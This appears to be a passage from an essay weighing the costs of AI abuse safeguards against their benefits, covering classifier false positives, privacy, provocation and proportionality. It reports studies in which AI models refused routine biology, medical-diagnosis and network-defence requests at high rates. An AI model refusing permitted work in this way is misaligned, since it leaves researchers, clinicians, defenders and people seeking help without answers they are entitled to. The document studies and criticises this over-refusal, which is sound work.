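Even a safeguard that few abusers evade may not be worth having if it blocks, accuses or exposes too many people who meant no harm. When abuse is rare, it can easily catch more innocent people than abusers, as with the weapons classifier.

### When most flags are wrong

Suppose 0.1% of a million chatbot conversations are abusive, and a classifier catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These figures are illustrative, although about 0.1% of searches did trigger the warning on Pornhub.

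| | Abusive | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |

Only 8.7% of the flags are correct. Catching every abusive conversation would raise that to 9.1%, whereas cutting the share of legitimate conversations that are flagged from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

It also depends on who uses the product. *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users* (Nurmi, Paju and colleagues, 2024) found that 11.1% of search sessions on the Tor search engine Ahmia sought CSAM. At that rate, the same classifier would be right 92% of the time. A penalty that is fair on such a site could be very unfair on a general chatbot.

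What a flag should lead to depends on how much harm a mistake does.

| Response to a flag | Effect on the 9,990 innocent conversations | Is one flag enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask what the user needs | About ten seconds each, or 28 hours in total | Yes |
| Refuse the request | The user loses an answer and may feel accused | Only if the answer could do serious harm |
| Ban the account | The user loses the service and saved work | No |
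| Report the user to the police | The user may face a search or an arrest | No |

The Conversation's *Blocks just move child porn under the counter* describes the warnings Google and Microsoft adopted in 2013 as a similar middle category between blocking a search and allowing it.

A second check makes harsher responses more defensible. If human reviewers confirm 90% of the correct flags and 2% of the mistaken ones, 855 abusive and 200 innocent conversations remain, so 81% of the confirmed flags are correct. Nearly one ban in five would still be a mistake, which is a good reason to allow appeals. Before a user is reported to the police, reviewers should also look for evidence that somebody is in danger.

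Waiting for several flags before acting protects legitimate users less than it seems to. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of innocent messages and its mistakes were independent, an innocent user would have a one in a million chance of being flagged on three messages in a row. But a nurse who treats overdoses may set off the same filter on every shift, so repeated flags may only show that the subject is part of the user's job.

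### Professionals

Over-refusal, or turning down legitimate requests, is now common in biology. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of AI model and software on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research. One task, designing molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, resembles work on antivenoms. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% across systems on these tasks, and from 1% to 62% on 46 tasks with a hidden hazard. Nearly every system refused the legitimate tasks more often than the hazardous ones.

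That comparison puts the filters at a disadvantage, because the researchers kept alarming words out of the hazardous tasks while the routine ones were full of them. Still, it shows that the filters react to such words. OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks before they reached GPT-5.5, and the model refused only another 4%.

Claude Fable 5 was even stricter with some medical questions. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) found that the model refused 17.4% of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam and 1,115 of 1,122 requests to suggest diagnoses for patients with rare diseases. Many of those patients had inherited childhood disorders such as phenylketonuria, which have no obvious connection with weapons. Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused almost none of the same questions. Anthropic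 had said a weaker model would answer the queries Fable 5 blocked, but the researchers found no sign of that in these tests. The company later rewrote the filter, so the refusal rates are probably lower now.

Safeguards can also block people who defend computer networks, because their work requires them to discuss attacks. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from students defending networks in an American competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests, a figure that includes evasive and overly general answers. They refused 43.8% of requests about making a system more secure.

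Requests in which students said they had permission were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for other requests. This may be because students mentioned permission mainly when the request was sensitive. But removing the statement cut refusals to 13.7%, although some requests might have succeeded on a second try anyway. There is good reason not to trust such a claim, since an attacker can type the same words, but much less reason to refuse a request because of it.

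Developers can reduce the burden on legitimate users without abandoning the safeguards. *BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 models and concluded that models can refuse more of the dangerous biology questions without refusing more of the harmless ones. The safeguards' benefits are harder to measure. *RefusalBench* (2026) calls it an open question whether cautious biology filters withhold meaningful help from attackers or mainly hinder research.

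### Survivors, young people and patients

Some people first mention abuse to a chatbot. Survivors of organised and ritual abuse have told British support services that ChatGPT referred them, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT as a First Step in Reporting Organised and Ritual Abuse* (2026). A chatbot that refused to discuss abuse would not have made those referrals.

In *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) showed chatbot replies to 19 people, many of them social workers and therapists, who work with vulnerable young people. The replies were real, but the researchers had used AI to help write the children's messages, which were based on documented cases. Several participants thought a bare refusal could do harm. One said that for a child who already feels alone, it reinforces the idea that "you can never reach out for any type of support".

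Participants were just as worried about some replies that did answer the request. In one scenario, a 14-year-old asked for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner, and a chatbot suggested gifts without mentioning the age gap. In another, a child who had failed a test asked where to find high bridges. Refusing less often would not have made these replies safer. Participants wanted chatbots to notice the danger, ask a question and direct the child to a person who could help.

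Participants also cared about how a chatbot presents that help. One participant doubted that a child who doesn't see her relationship as abusive would call a service with "sexual assault" in its name. These are professionals' opinions about single replies, so they don't show what happens to children after a refusal.

Ni and Yang (2025) argue in *Even GPT Can Reject Me* that cutting off a distressed user can itself cause harm. They propose that the chatbot acknowledge the distress, explain the limit in plain language and offer a choice of next steps. This is a hypothesis with no trial to support it, but the approach would take little effort and doesn't require the chatbot to provide anything dangerous.

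Safeguards can also make a model respond badly without refusing. In an example from *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026), a client relived a sexual assault as part of a therapy exercise, and Qwen 3.5 responded as if the assault were still happening and urged the client to contact the emergency services. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026) describes Claude answering a question about hidden cameras or trackers by first suggesting that feeling watched might be a sign of a mental-health condition, which a stalker might well tell his victim too.

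Filters can flag ordinary advice and still miss harmful replies. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, ran three moderation systems on 258 transcripts of counselling sessions. OpenAI's system flagged 2% and Google's flagged 1%. Meta's Llama Guard flagged 28%, mostly because it treats specialised medical, legal or financial advice as unsafe. Yet it caught only 34% of the counsellors' harmful replies, and the other two caught less than 10%.

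The same category accounts for most of Llama Guard's flags on answers about reproductive health, according to *RELIANCE* (2026). A sex educator who builds a chatbot with this filter would need to switch that category off, because it flags the advice people came for. Participants in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) worried that chatbots might censor information about abortion and contraception in some American states, but the study did not measure whether companies were doing this.

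### Panic and anger after a warning

The reThink project on Pornhub offers a rare record of how people react when software flags them for a suspected serious offence. Scanlan and colleagues looked at notes on people who contacted the Stop It Now helpline, apparently because of the project. After a single warning, some were terrified that they were on a watch list or would go to jail. Others treated the helpline as technical support and got angry when staff couldn't remove the warning. Some wanted help to change their behaviour, and a few called to waste time or for sexual gratification.

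The evaluators don't say how many people were in each group, and they don't count those who panicked but didn't call. It's also impossible to tell how many of the frightened callers were innocent.

The chatbot handled many users badly. About 80% chose from its buttons, which generally worked, but half of the typed conversations that the evaluators examined went wrong in some way. The chatbot used the same script for someone who wrote "I accidently searched child how do I get off this" and someone who asked why he liked young girls. Some users seemed to need help with depression or suicidal thoughts, so the evaluators suggest adding a link to a service such as Samaritans.

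If nobody has reported the user, the warning could say so to reduce the panic. But messages about arrest and tracing were among the most effective in the honeypot trials, so reassuring innocent users may also reassure guilty ones. On a general chatbot, where most flags are likely to be wrong, a calmer message is the better choice.

Fear can also keep people who want to stop offending from seeking help. Nurmi and colleagues surveyed people who had searched for CSAM on three Tor search engines. Of those who answered each question, 48.1% wanted to stop, 14.0% had sought help and 3.7% had received it. The respondents were anonymous volunteers, so the percentages may not apply to all offenders. Participants in *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending* generally believed that telling a professional would lead to their arrest, and *Identity under threat* lists exposure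 and being reported among the fears that keep people from seeking help.

A chatbot that reported anyone who admitted a sexual interest in children would probably deter people from using it to seek help. A company should treat someone who asks for help with his thoughts differently from someone who asks for images or describes a child in danger. Before users disclose anything, it should also explain what it would report.

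### Privacy

To find abuse, software has to scan everyone's conversations, including those about illness, sex or a violent partner. An identity check can link these conversations to a user's legal name. A data breach, court order or dishonest employee could expose the conversations and the name, and a question about abortion could be used as evidence where abortion is banned.

Some people use chatbots because they can't ask anyone else. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) found that many LGBTQ+ participants hesitated to take sensitive questions to online communities and turned to chatbots instead. It also points out that age-verification laws are making it harder to take part in those communities anonymously. If chatbots require ID too, a teenager who hasn't come out to his family may have nowhere left to ask.

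The best reply to the privacy objection is that victims have privacy too. Florence relied on his own anonymity while he gave strangers a woman's home address. In the Florida case, OpenAI's monitoring led officers to a woman whose former boyfriend had said he would kill her. If a company already stores conversations, an automatic scan that creates no new record adds little risk for users.

That reply is convincing for automatic scanning of conversations that a company would store anyway. It is weaker for human review, which shows private messages to a stranger, and weaker still for collecting identity documents, which the company doesn't otherwise need.

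Companies can often get the same protection with less information. An outside service could check a document, tell the chatbot company only that the user is over 18, then delete the document. Sometimes no check is necessary. One practitioner interviewed by Cha and colleagues suggested that a chatbot could state what is available at each age instead of asking a child's age.

### Can heavy controls provoke abuse?

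Wortley's work on prisons led him to argue that controls can provoke the behaviour they are meant to prevent. Searches, locked doors and constant supervision give prisoners fewer chances to fight, but they also make prisoners more frustrated and more willing to take the chances that remain. He recommended removing provocations as well as opportunities, and relaxing any control that causes more trouble than it prevents. In a chatbot, the likely provocations are a curt refusal, a lecture or an unexplained ban.

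Pornhub users who saw the warning were angry, and some insulted the chatbot or insisted that they had done nothing wrong. But searches that triggered the warning became rarer during the project, so the anger didn't lead to an overall increase in them.

Sessions with eight or more warnings come closest to the pattern Wortley describes. The share of searches that triggered the warning rose between the beginning and middle of these sessions, as it would if warnings made people more determined, but had fallen again by the last quarter. People may also have been rewording searches that had failed, which could explain the rise. And because the evaluators selected these sessions by their number of warnings, the sample was bound to include the most persistent users.

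The randomised honeypot trials are a better test, and none of their warnings increased attempts to enter the fake sites. But a single warning is a mild safeguard, and no published trial seems to have tested whether harsher chatbot refusals or bans provoke more retaliation.

Heavy controls, like other provocations, probably matter less in a chatbot than in a prison, except perhaps to someone who suddenly loses access to a daily companion. Wortley's argument supports explaining decisions and correcting mistakes quickly, but it is a poor reason to remove a block that prevents serious harm.

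### Surveillance and exclusion

Critics of situational crime prevention have long feared that it leads to a society of cameras, gates and guards. Whoever controls a space decides who looks suspicious and can turn them away without proving that they have done anything wrong. The people turned away are often young or poor.

Defenders of these safeguards answer that changing a design can be less intrusive than punishment. A steering lock makes a car harder to steal without monitoring anyone, and it saves a teenager who might have stolen the car from getting a criminal record. Similarly, a character site can delete home addresses from replies without knowing who typed them.

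This answer works for safeguards that change what a product can do, but much less well for those that collect information about users. Account monitoring is surveillance, even when justified, and its mistakes affect people who have had no trial. These safeguards can also exclude people. Someone without a passport may fail an identity check, and someone whose job involves poisons may keep losing access.

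A related fear is that a system built to stop one abuse will spread to other uses. When Google and Microsoft introduced their search filters, The Conversation predicted that many people would not trust the British government to stop at child abuse. Britain has since imposed age checks on lawful pornography, so the fear of wider controls was reasonable. But Parliament did this through a public law enforced by a regulator, rather than by quietly adding words to a list of blocked searches. Companies can expand their own filters without public debate, so they should publish the categories their filters cover and let outsiders test them.

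### What makes a safeguard proportionate

A safeguard is easier to justify the more of these conditions it meets:

1. It targets a specific and serious abuse, and would prevent a worthwhile share of it even after some users go elsewhere.
2. The penalty matches the strength of the evidence, so that a flag too weak for a ban leads only to a question or a refusal.
3. No less intrusive measure would work about as well. A company should consider changing a feature before it inspects users or collects their documents.
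4. The company has measured mistakes among the people most likely to suffer them, such as nurses, security staff and abuse survivors, as well as the average.
5. A person whom it blocks by mistake can quickly get a safe alternative, an appeal or verified access.
6. Its strictness suits the service. Wintermute and colleagues argue that an open consumer assistant and a restricted platform for verified scientists should not have to meet the same standard.

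Comparing Grok's edited photographs with the originals before posting them would be a good safeguard in most respects. The harm is serious, the check doesn't require the user's name, and a user blocked by mistake loses only a picture. Requiring a passport from every chatbot user to stop romance scams would be a poor safeguard, because scammers can buy verified accounts while everyone else loses their anonymity.

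The earlier example of a weapons classifier that blocks 481 harmless queries to stop 19 dangerous ones is harder to judge. It may be proportionate if one dangerous answer could help someone kill thousands of people and the blocked scientists can apply for access. The same ratio would be indefensible if the company banned everyone whose query was blocked, or if the filter were only meant to stop insults.
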